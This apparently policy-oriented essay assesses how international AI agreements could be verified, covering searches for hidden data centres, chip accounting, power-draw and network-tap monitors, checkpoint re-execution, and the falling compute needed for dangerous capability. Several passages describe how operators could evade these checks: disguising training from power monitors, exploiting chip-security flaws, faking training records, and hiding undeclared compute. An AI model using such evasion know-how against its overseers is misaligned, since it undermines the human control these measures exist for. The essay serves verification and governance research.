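Thermal images help show whether a site is running. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider infrared imaging particularly promising in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, because computing hardware gives off heat that is hard to mask. But heat does not reveal what the machines are computing. The Space.com article *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes a 3.5-metre-resolution image of heat escaping from a data centre in Rockdale, Texas. The centre mines bitcoin, and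 the best-known mine in the town uses 700 MW, as much as a very large AI site.

### Clymer's classifier

The 10 MW figure comes largely from one experiment. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier, a program that judges from satellite images whether a site is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that, when tested on sites whose identity and size were already known, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones. Those had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

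Four sites are too few to establish a limit. A program that recognised half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6 per cent of the time (0.5⁴). The sample also had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program might begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure depends on a single analysis and that more effort might reveal smaller sites. They do not say how often the program mistook an ordinary building for a data centre, which anyone using it to search a whole country would need to know.

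How much computing fits under 10 MW also depends on the chips. The Huawei data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 MW for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. An American site in Epoch AI's *Fluidstack Lake Mariner* has 20,000 H100-equivalents on 16 MW. At those rates, 10 MW would supply about 4,800 H100-equivalents at the Huawei site and 12,500 at the American one. A country that has to rely on less efficient chips would therefore find it harder to fit the same amount of computing below the limit.

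### Electricity, paperwork and people

Besides remote sensing, Wasil and colleagues list four national technical means, which are methods a state can use without the consent of the country it suspects: energy monitoring, customs data analysis, financial intelligence and whistleblowers.

Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. At 10 MW, a load this steady stands out in a utility's records. But smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have similar records, and the US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. At 0.1 MW, the load looks like that of a mid-sized business with refrigerators, and the United States has millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

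The records are also hard to get. A government hiding a data centre would be unlikely to order its utilities to hand them over, so a rival would need spies. Aircraft can take much sharper pictures than satellites, but they need the government's permission to fly over the country. Satellites need no permission, so they are the natural first step. The IAEA already uses satellite images to assess what governments report about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections.

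Investigators could look for a hidden data centre by tracing its chips through customs and sales records. If a region imports many more chips than its declared data centres could use, they should find out where the rest went. American officials already run similar checks on weapons buyers, before and after shipment, under a programme called Blue Lantern. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, points out that data centres contain many other specialised components, so records from the suppliers of those components could also reveal a hidden site.

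Banks could report unusual purchases of AI hardware, as they now report suspected money laundering. In the early 2010s, one money laundering report led American investigators to uncover an international bribery scheme and seize more than $100 million. Financial records are most useful when a buyer makes large purchases through ordinary banks, and least useful against a state that controls its own banking system.

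Insiders could reveal what the machines are for, which pictures and records don't show. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 per cent of the penalties their information leads to. Merrill Lynch paid $415 million in a 2016 settlement for misusing customers' money, and the three people who had exposed it later shared $83 million. But the people running a secret government data centre would have much more to fear than a banker does, and their government could cut them off from outsiders. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest regular in-person interviews, but inspectors would have to know whom to interview.

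Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that governments could use intelligence from human sources to look for hidden data centres within a year, since they have long spied on foreign technology. Sensors that detect vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions are less useful in a search because someone has to place them near the suspected site, so they can only confirm an existing suspicion.

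### How much AI hardware is unaccounted for?

Another approach is to count the chips that manufacturers have sold and subtract those that researchers can account for. Koopmanschap and Barten write that Epoch AI had located sites holding 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The two figures are estimates from different dates, and the 20.2 million are H100-equivalents, not individual chips. Epoch AI has since found many more sites.

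| Date of estimate | Share of world AI computing capacity at located sites | Details |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | About 15% | 13 US sites with 2.5 million of roughly 15 million H100-equivalents |
| 31 March 2026 | 26% | 5.2 million of 20.2 million |
| September 2026 | 44% | 86 sites |
| 3 December 2026 | 46% | 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79% |

The first two rows come from Epoch AI's database launch and its later study of the largest sites, the third from its *AI data centers*, and the last from its methodology.

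In thirteen months, the researchers about tripled the share of the world's AI computing capacity that they had located, without any government's powers of investigation. This suggests that much of the capacity was missing from the early counts only because nobody had looked for it yet. The researchers started with the largest American sites, and they think that the many data centres below 100 MW still absent from the database could add up to a significant amount of capacity. They doubt that many sites are larger than the ones they have found. But the confidence interval is so wide that they may have located less than a third of the world's capacity or more than three quarters.

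More of the hardware has a known owner than a known address. For Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, researchers estimated total sales from the chip companies' accounts and then assigned the chips to buyers, using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the total at the end of 2025. With the other owners that Epoch AI names, the traced amount comes to 15.7 million H100-equivalents:

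20.2 million sold − 15.7 million traced = 4.5 million untraced

Not all of the 4.5 million H100-equivalents could be in hidden data centres. About 1.12 million of them belong to companies in China, which Epoch AI counts as a group. The remaining 3.36 million or so belong to "other" owners. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes most of these owners, who include smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which has 850 MW of data centres, as well as government-backed projects, businesses that buy their own chips, and national laboratories. A researcher with more time, or an official who could demand answers, could identify many of them.

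Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect that further work would trace much of the 4.5 million and leave "on the order of a million" untraced. They give no calculation for this judgement. Reaching one million would require tracing about 78 per cent of the 4.5 million.

The estimate of one million H100-equivalents is meant as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. That is not very reassuring, since it is about the capacity of Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre in the world by computing power. A single hidden site of that size is unlikely, because it would need about 800 MW. But the same chips could fill ten sites of 100,000 or a hundred sites of 10,000, and each of the 100,000-chip sites could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month.

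The bound is also less certain than the subtraction makes it look. Five per cent of 20.2 million is about a million, so an error of that size in the sales estimates could double the remainder or eliminate it. The figures end with 2025, and Epoch AI estimates smuggled chips separately.

A more serious problem is that knowing who owns a chip does not reveal where it is. Epoch AI's ownership figures do not even record the country. A company whose purchases are fully documented could install some of its chips at an undeclared site, perhaps on its government's orders, and the subtraction would still count them as traced. The bound holds only if the known owners are honest about where they keep their chips, and inspection treaties exist because governments do not trust one another to be honest.

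### How many innocent sites would inspectors visit?

A search can also fail by producing too many suspects. Suppose a screening method, such as combining satellite images with electricity records, wrongly flags 5 per cent of innocent sites. This figure is an assumption, because nobody has measured the real rate. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim that estimates how many data centres of each size exist. Almost all of these are innocent, since they store company records, run websites or do permitted AI work.

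| Smallest site the inspectors look for | Innocent sites to screen | False alarms at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents (10 MW) | 335 to 1,325 data centres | 17 to 66 |
| 1,000 H100-equivalents (1 MW) | 1,325 to 30,000 data centres | 66 to 1,500 |
| 100 H100-equivalents (0.1 MW) | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres | 500 to 1,500 |
| 100, including other businesses with similar electricity use | 1 million (assumed) | 50,000 |

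An inspectorate could visit 66 sites in a year. 1,500 sites would be about twice the number of nuclear facilities the IAEA monitors, and 50,000 would be far too many to inspect. The million assumed in the last row is probably too low, given how many mid-sized commercial customers the United States alone has.

Suppose ten hidden sites exist and the screening flags all of them. About one visit in eight would uncover a violation if there were 66 false alarms, but only one in 5,000 would if there were 50,000. Long before inspectors made that many visits, companies would object to strangers in their server rooms and governments would start refusing inspections. They could easily refuse under the draft treaty, because the United States and China can each veto a challenge inspection.

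Requiring two independent warnings would reduce false alarms, but inspectors would miss more real violations. If satellite images and electricity records each flagged 5 per cent of innocent sites, and their mistakes were unrelated, only 0.25 per cent would be flagged by both, and false alarms would fall from 50,000 to 2,500. If each method caught 80 per cent of hidden sites, only 64 per cent would be flagged by both, so inspectors would miss about four of the ten hidden sites.

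Even these numbers are too optimistic about finding small sites, because they use a 5 per cent error rate for every size. At 100 H100-equivalents, neither the cooling equipment nor the electricity use looks unusual, so a screening method would either flag a far larger share of other buildings or miss most of the hidden data centres.

### What a fair test would look like

Outsiders can probably find most data centres that nobody is trying to hide, down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but their chances drop sharply below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think the largest of these would be difficult to hide. Baker and colleagues also expect that a well-hidden site with strong security would be hard to find with the available methods. The range could be wrong in either direction. Intelligence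 agencies may be able to find much smaller sites than academics can, but they do not publish their results, and nobody outside them has studied deliberate concealment in any depth.

The sceptics are therefore right about small sites and mostly wrong about the very large ones that companies now use for frontier training. For mid-sized sites, the answer depends on an error rate that nobody has measured. Wasil and colleagues call for exercises in which one team tries to defeat a verification scheme, and a version of these could be used to measure that rate.

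A government would choose a region and compile a complete list of its data centres from permits, tax files and utility records. It would keep the list from the searchers and give them only satellite images at first, then electricity data, then customs and financial records, and finally the chance to interview people. It would score them after each stage, separately for each size of site, to measure what each method adds and how many other buildings it wrongly flags. The sample would have to be much larger than Clymer's. If the searchers found all of 59 randomly chosen sites in one size class, the government could be 95 per cent confident that the true miss rate was below one in twenty.

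That trial would measure only how well searchers find sites that nobody is hiding. To test concealment, the host government would have to build some sites and do its best to keep them secret. These sites would not need AI chips, since electric heaters could draw the same power and give off the same heat. Under Epoch AI's cost model, construction without the computing hardware costs about $12 billion per gigawatt, or $120 million for a 10 MW site. Dummy sites would test detection by satellite and electricity records, but not by tracing chips. Their staff would also have less reason to talk than people who believed they were building something dangerous.

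## Can declared data centres be checked without exposing secrets?

When a government declares a data centre, inspectors no longer have to search for it, but they still have to find out what its chips are computing. No operator would agree to the easiest method, which would be to let inspectors read the model's weights, training data and code. A company would be giving away its main product, and a government might be showing a rival the software behind its weapons. Inspectors therefore need to learn whether the operator is keeping to the rules without learning much else.

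*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and colleagues, breaks this problem into three claims that an operator would have to support: that its chips did the work it declared, that this work complied with the rules, and that the same chips did no other large job. The last claim is the hardest to support, because an operator can't produce records of work it didn't do. The paper covers only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months, so small users would be left alone.

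### Six layers of checks

Baker and colleagues describe six ways to check these claims. They call them layers because each could work alone if complete, and several together would cover one another's weak points.

| Layer | What inspectors would obtain | What it could help show | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip used | What the chips computed, and that they did nothing else | Early versions on sale, but probably not secure against a state |
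| Network taps | Data passing between chips or servers | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Mostly designs |
| Analogue sensors | Power draw, temperature, electromagnetic signals | Whether the total computing fits the declared total | Tests on single chips and simulations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Any of the claims | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Answers from staff, and contradictions between them | Any of the claims | Could start soon |
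| National intelligence | Human sources, intercepted messages, access to computers | Any of the claims | Agencies exist, but their success rate is unknown |

Checks inside the chips would be the most precise, because inspectors would not have to infer anything from outside. Secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software, which could sign a certificate showing what code and data produced each result. A related feature, confidential computing, lets an agreed program examine encrypted data and release only its conclusion. Britain's AI Security Institute has used it to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. But everyone in that pilot wanted it to succeed, and the tests were of a model, not of a data centre's record of its own work.

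A hostile state would be a much harder test. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own versions of such features and those of its competitor AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw once the chip is made, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Inspectors might also distrust any chip designed by a company in the operator's own country.

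Taps and sensors avoid some of these problems because technicians can attach them to existing chips, and both sides can take sample devices apart to look for hidden functions. The strongest taps would capture everything that passes between individual chips, but manufacturers would first have to redesign the equipment that connects the chips. Tapping only the lines between a data centre and the outside world is much easier. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya puts the initial cost at less than 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site.

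*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for such a device. The device converts everything that enters or leaves the data centre into hashes, which are short codes that identify data without revealing it. The inspectors receive only the hashes. They can later pick some at random and require the operator to send the original data to a secure facility, where altered data would no longer match its hash. The operator can use a passive optical splitter to monitor everything sent to the inspectors, so neither side has to trust the other's processors.

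Random sampling keeps the number of checks manageable. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record (1 − 0.999³²⁰⁰), however many records there were. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months. However, a tap at the boundary makes it hard to get the results of forbidden work out of the building but does not directly reveal the work.

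Inspectors could also limit what a data centre can do. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart suggest letting a group of, for example, 128 chips exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the rest of the site. The slow connection could carry text answers to customers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips must exchange to train a big model together. Inspectors would need access to the cables but not to any code. This would suit a data centre that had declared no large training runs, but would be useless for one allowed to carry them out.

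The three layers that rely on people need the least new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors and Google DeepMind's on Gemini lists 1,254, and many of them would probably notice a large violation. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send employees to a building that the inspectors control, where each could privately compare the company's declarations with what they had seen at work. Since everyone would go, the company could not tell who had reported something. Interviewers could also catch people who did not intend to confess, if their stories did not match.

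Intelligence agencies can investigate without a country's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them. But a government could give secret work to a small, loyal team, and the more of the research AI systems do, the fewer people will know about it.

### Checking a training run by repeating parts of it

Inspectors could check a declared training run without watching it continuously. They would combine two methods: repeating randomly chosen parts of the run, and compute accounting, which means comparing the declared work with everything the chips could have done. The check would have four steps:

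1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model. It gives the inspectors a hash of each checkpoint and of the code and data, so that it cannot change them later.
2. The inspectors choose some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random. A secure computer cluster starts from the first of each pair and repeats the declared training up to the second.
3. The cluster compares its result with the checkpoint that the developer saved, and reports only whether they match.
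4. The inspectors add up the computing in all the confirmed work. They compare it with the number of chips, the hours those chips were available and the power they drew.

Both sides have to trust the secure cluster. The inspectors would supply and run its chips so that the developer could not fake the result. The developer would control the doors and cables to stop the inspectors from taking the model. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a similar arrangement, in which network taps collect evidence and computers cut off from all networks evaluate random samples of it.

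The match will rarely be exact, because AI chips introduce small random differences. In some experiments, these were small compared with the signs of a false declaration. A developer might also fabricate a record that passes the test. Researchers have devised further checks to catch this, but none is mathematically guaranteed to work. One of the most powerful requires the training data to be in a random order, which is impossible when a model generates its own data as it trains. This happens in some reinforcement learning, where a model learns by trial and error.

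For a simple example of compute accounting, take a data centre with 10,000 H100s and a period of 30 days, or 720 hours:

10,000 chips × 720 hours = 7.2 million chip-hours

At 40 per cent of its peak rate, an H100 performs about 1.44 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. Suppose the developer declares a training run of 7.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the repeated parts all match:

7.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ 1.44 × 10¹⁸ = 5 million chip-hours

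Another 1.8 million chip-hours went to answering customers' questions, which inspectors can check by repeating a random sample of the answers. That leaves 400,000 chip-hours, or 5.6 per cent, unexplained. If the power meters show that the chips were idle for that time, the operator has nothing more to explain. If the chips were drawing full power, they could have completed an undeclared run of about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP.

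The result depends heavily on the assumed efficiency. If the developer's software actually reached 50 per cent of the peak rate, the declared run took only 4 million chip-hours, which would leave 1.4 million unexplained. That is enough for 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well above the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training. Inspectors could guard against this by always assuming high efficiency, but then an honest developer with slower software would seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such developers improve their software, but rival governments might be reluctant to do this for each other.

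Compute accounting also requires a reliable count of chips. The IAEA's member states file itemised lists of the nuclear material at each facility, and the agency compares them with what its inspectors measure. Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, proposes similar confidential lists of data-centre hardware. Krawec rates the idea as hard to carry out at present because no international body has the authority to demand such lists.

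### What the first tests found

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, used measurements from the A100, an older Nvidia chip, to estimate the largest amount of hidden computing that a perfect power meter could fail to rule out. With power readings alone, an operator could hide work equal to at least 41 per cent of the chip's capacity, and the most pessimistic calculation gave 116 per cent. The figure can exceed 100 per cent because the chip performs less precise operations faster than those used to define its capacity. When inspectors could also repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, the share fell to 5.9 per cent.

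Whether 5.9 per cent is good enough depends on the rule. At their peak rate, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 30 days. If the A100 results held for them, the operator could hide this much each month:

0.059 × 2.6 × 10²⁶ ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP

That is fifteen times the draft treaty's limit, but the operator would need more than six months to hide a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold Belfield proposes. The best version of this method could therefore support an agreement on very large training runs, but not a ban with a limit as low as the draft treaty's. Power readings alone would support neither, since 41 per cent of the monthly total is more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

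Researchers have also tried to identify what kind of work a chip is doing. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power supply of a single H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded the current for five seconds at a time while the chip ran 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of computing. From these recordings, a program could distinguish between training, running finished models and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models it had not encountered before.

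The researchers then disguised the training in four ways, each of which slowed it. A program prepared for other disguises still detected at least 99 per cent of the training under three of them. Under the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, and at least 98 per cent after the researchers added a rule to look for one telltale feature of training.

In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested a monitor, also on one H200, that learns only what the declared work looks like and raises an alarm at anything else, so inspectors need not anticipate disguises. It caught all 188 episodes of training that Kimpson had hidden among declared work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. However, it depends on a clean recording of the declared work. With one faulty recording, it missed all 188 episodes and gave no sign that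 anything was wrong. Inspectors can expose some such failures by running known training as a test, but Kimpson found another that this test would not reveal.

If each chip's monitor raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 100,000 chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. An inspector would have to ignore isolated alarms and look for many chips departing from the declared work together, as they would in a large training run. Nobody has yet tried this approach on a real cluster.

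A single meter for a whole data centre would be cheaper. In simulations reported in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), this method detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Only one of eight disguises defeated it over short periods, and a full day's readings still revealed at least 87 per cent of the runs that used that disguise. In small-scale training, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing for the same result. Because evasion takes so much extra computing, the method still has some value as a deterrent.

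These results are encouraging, but they come from single chips, small models and simulations. The researchers also invented the disguises themselves, and Kimpson did not test an operator who studies the detector and adapts to it, as an intelligence agency would. A shortage of people and money is limiting progress, according to *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, a report from a workshop on the subject. In July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support such tools, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*.

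### Access that reassures one side exposes the other

Even with better instruments, governments would still fear what inspectors might learn. An article in War on the Rocks, an American magazine on defence and foreign policy, applies an argument by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. The access that lets a state check whether its rival is complying may also reveal weaknesses that it could exploit in a later crisis or war. Inspectors need enough access to confirm compliance but not so much that it endangers the state they inspect, and for some weapons no level of access meets both conditions.

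The 1963 talks on a complete ban on nuclear tests ran into this difficulty. Seismographs could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspectors would have to visit suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt each government could tolerate, rather than technical calculations. Inspections could also serve as cover for spying. The two sides disagreed on other points too, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the only kind that required intrusive checks.

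How much inspectors learn by accident depends on the technology. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, another political scientist, contrast missiles in silos with biological weapons. A silo is large, stays in one place and is hard to mistake for anything else, so analysts can count silos from satellite images without entering a base. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or a biological weapon. To find out which, inspectors must enter the plant, where they may see valuable processes that have nothing to do with weapons. This helps explain why the Biological Weapons Convention still has no permanent inspection system, although disputes over export controls and defensive research also contributed.

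An AI data centre is as conspicuous as a missile silo, but the same chips may be used to train a commercial model, analyse intelligence and support the army. An inspector who measured how the chips were connected and how busy they were could learn which sites are used for secret work, and how quickly the country could gather computing power in an emergency.

Physical inspections can often replace verification technology that is not ready, as Scher and Thiergart argue. In September, David Sacks said of China that, unlike with the Soviet Union, "we don't have trust and we can't verify," according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). His remark is too pessimistic about what is possible, but about right for what the US and Chinese governments could do at short notice with technical devices alone.

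### Releasing only the result

Supporters of verification reply that the trade-off depends partly on how the inspection is designed. An inspector in 1963 had to visit the site and could not forget what he saw, whereas a secure cluster can examine a model, report "match" or "no match", and then erase everything. The War on the Rocks article calls the necessary property filterability. The system must separate the evidence of compliance from all other information, and the inspected side must be able to confirm what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The design by Cankaya and colleagues is meant to achieve this by sending the inspectors only hashes, over a line that the operator can watch.

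The idea has support in China as well. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article published by Tsinghua University, that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (24 November 2026), Shih, Song and other Chinese and Western researchers discuss how to turn broad goals into claims that somebody can check, and distinguish between oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. Roughly, interviews and visits count as oversight, cryptographic certificates as proof, and taps and meters as infrastructure.

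Shih and colleagues consider the three approaches complementary. That seems right, because each leaves a gap that another might fill. For example, a cryptographic proof can show that a declared computation took place, but not that the chips did nothing else, so inspectors would also want power readings or talks with the staff. Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms differ in maturity, and that finding arrangements acceptable to both countries will take more research, testing and discussion with officials and companies.

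Whether filtering can withstand a determined state is still "conjecture", according to War on the Rocks. Nobody has run a complete system of this kind in a working data centre. The secure facility would also be a tempting target, because operators would have to send it the secrets they want to protect. The workshop report describes that transfer as a key difficulty.

Even a perfect filter that passed only reports of compliance would leak some information. Each report is harmless on its own, but a long series could show how often a laboratory runs experiments and how reliable its chips are. Combined with satellite pictures, job advertisements and research papers, the reports might reveal when the next model is due. A government also has to consider what a rival's future AI systems could extract from records the rival stores today. Better analysis would therefore help inspectors catch violations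 but also make disclosures more revealing.

These doubts can be partly tested. Baker and colleagues recommend that developers first try the devices in pilot programmes, and that expert attackers, such as intelligence agencies or entrants in an international competition, then try to defeat them before factories mass-produce them. An attacker could try both to hide a training run from the inspectors and to steal a model through the inspectors' equipment. A device would have to withstand both attacks, because inspectors need to detect hidden training runs and operators need to protect their models.

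## Will dangerous AI keep needing large data centres?

Satellite searches, power meters, network taps and chip registries work best against a developer who needs tens of thousands of chips, and would be almost useless against one who needs a few dozen. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) argues that a limit on training compute works only while advanced models take large, monitored clusters to train and models trained below the limit remain harmless. The AI Act's threshold depends on similar assumptions, as do chip controls, which achieve little by denying a country 100,000 chips if it needs only 1,000.

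Compute thresholds can become outdated quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train GPT-5, released in August 2025. Less than six months later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model trained with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly an eleventh as much. On an index that combines many tests, Kimi K2.5 scored 148 and GPT-5 scored 150, well within the margin of error. Kimi K2.5 is below the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, while GPT-5 is far above it if Epoch AI's speculative estimate is roughly right.

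### How fast the requirement falls

Researchers call this trend algorithmic progress, although much of it may come from better training data. They measure it by how much less compute developers need each year to reach a fixed level of capability. Ho and others estimated in 2024, using data from 2012 to 2023, that the compute needed falls threefold each year. This is the best-known estimate, and the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues uses it. Newer estimates range from about twofold to sixtyfold a year.

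Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as follows:

C = k × ln F + b

Here k is the gain from adding compute while keeping the same methods, and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared large and small models that a developer had built in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of:

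e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

The result is very sensitive to k, which the researchers could estimate for only three model families, all from Meta. Using the estimate from one family gives a fourfold fall, while using another gives a twentyfold fall. With statistical error included, the estimated fall ranges from a factor of 1, meaning no progress, to a factor of 50.

The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each level of capability, it fits a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached that level with less compute than any before them. A weighted average of the slopes implies that the compute needed falls sixtyfold each year, while the median implies sixteenfold. Such lines often rest on a handful of models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* shows how badly wrong an estimate based on so few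 models can be. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. Over a full year, that pace would cut the compute needed by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million.

The lowest central estimate, an improvement of about 2.23 times a year, comes from experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer needed 6.3 times less compute at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, so its advantage grew with the size of the run. The estimate extrapolates these results to 10²³ FLOP, but the largest experiments used only 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the study leaves out gains from post-training.

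Two other estimates are near the low end. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) derives a figure of about 3.5 times a year from the length of the tasks that models can complete. According to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Dario Amodei, who can see Anthropic's internal figures, made a guess in 2025 of about 4 times. Epoch AI's essay gives a higher best guess of 10 times, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50.

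The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold figure covers only pre-training, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, while MIRI's includes later stages. MIRI's also measures how little compute latecomers need to catch up, which is what matters for a hidden project. But some latecomers train on the outputs of larger models, and the calculations usually leave out the compute used to train those larger models. Latecomers couldn't do this if a scheme kept the larger models from existing, so sixtyfold is probably too fast for a world with working limits.

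### From 100,000 chips to 10,000

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained on 100,000 H100-equivalents. If the requirement falls threefold a year and the run lasts equally long, 10,000 are enough after:

log(100,000 ÷ 10,000) ÷ log 3 = 1 ÷ 0.477 ≈ 2.1 years

The table repeats the calculation for other published rates. Its last column uses the size of the largest cluster that the draft treaty would leave unregistered.

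| Yearly fall | Source | Time until 10,000 are enough | Until 1,000 | Until 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23× | *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.9 years | 5.7 years | 10.9 years |
| 3× | Ho and others, 2024 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI | 1 year | 2 years | 3.8 years |
| 60× | MIRI | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

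Searches for data centres become unreliable below 10,000 H100-equivalents. At the slowest rate in the table, an authority would have almost three years after a dangerous capability first appears before that much computing power is enough to produce it. At the fastest rate it would have seven months, which is too little time to negotiate a treaty. Developers can also spread training over many smaller sites, though this makes it less efficient.

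The table is too pessimistic in one respect, because it includes only the final training run. AI companies use most of their compute for experiments, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A hidden project that could not copy a known method would need extra chips to develop its own.

The rate could also change. The switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and training data together account for 88 per cent of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues traced, and both help large runs more than small ones. If most progress is like this, a worldwide cap on compute would by itself slow the fall. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which capability eventually stops rising once compute stops growing. It also suggests that researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their runs were getting larger.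 Under a cap, they might look for methods suited to small ones, and the cap would then slow the fall less.

AI systems that do AI research could push the rate up. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models whether such progress could keep accelerating without more chips or people. That would require AI to take over more research tasks fast enough, and also to do more work per unit of compute fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. For the second condition, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff:

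0.92 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.07

Acceleration requires a result above 1, and recent data put the result almost exactly at that threshold. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations, but Tadepalli warns against reading this figure as a probability. The rate of efficiency progress was the largest source of uncertainty.

### Copying, theft and imitation

Once a model exists, its capabilities can spread beyond large data centres much faster, because anyone who obtains the weights can run it on a few chips, as Barnett points out.

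The simplest way to get them is to download an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports how well such models can hack. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months.

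Other measurements give similar lags. In May, Epoch AI found a gap of four months in general capability, and in October its *Open-weight models* put the gap in hacking ability at six to seven months. Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. Even ten months is short compared with most of the times in the table. The White House's voluntary framework does not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

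A thief could obtain a closed model even sooner. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and closed models are files of the same kind. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, thinks company security is unlikely to withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Even if a government deleted a dangerous model, it could hardly prove to its rivals that no copy survived.

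A developer can imitate a stronger model without stealing its weights by collecting its answers and training a smaller model on them, a method often called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of BERT's performance with about 3 per cent of the training compute. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on answers from its Claude models.

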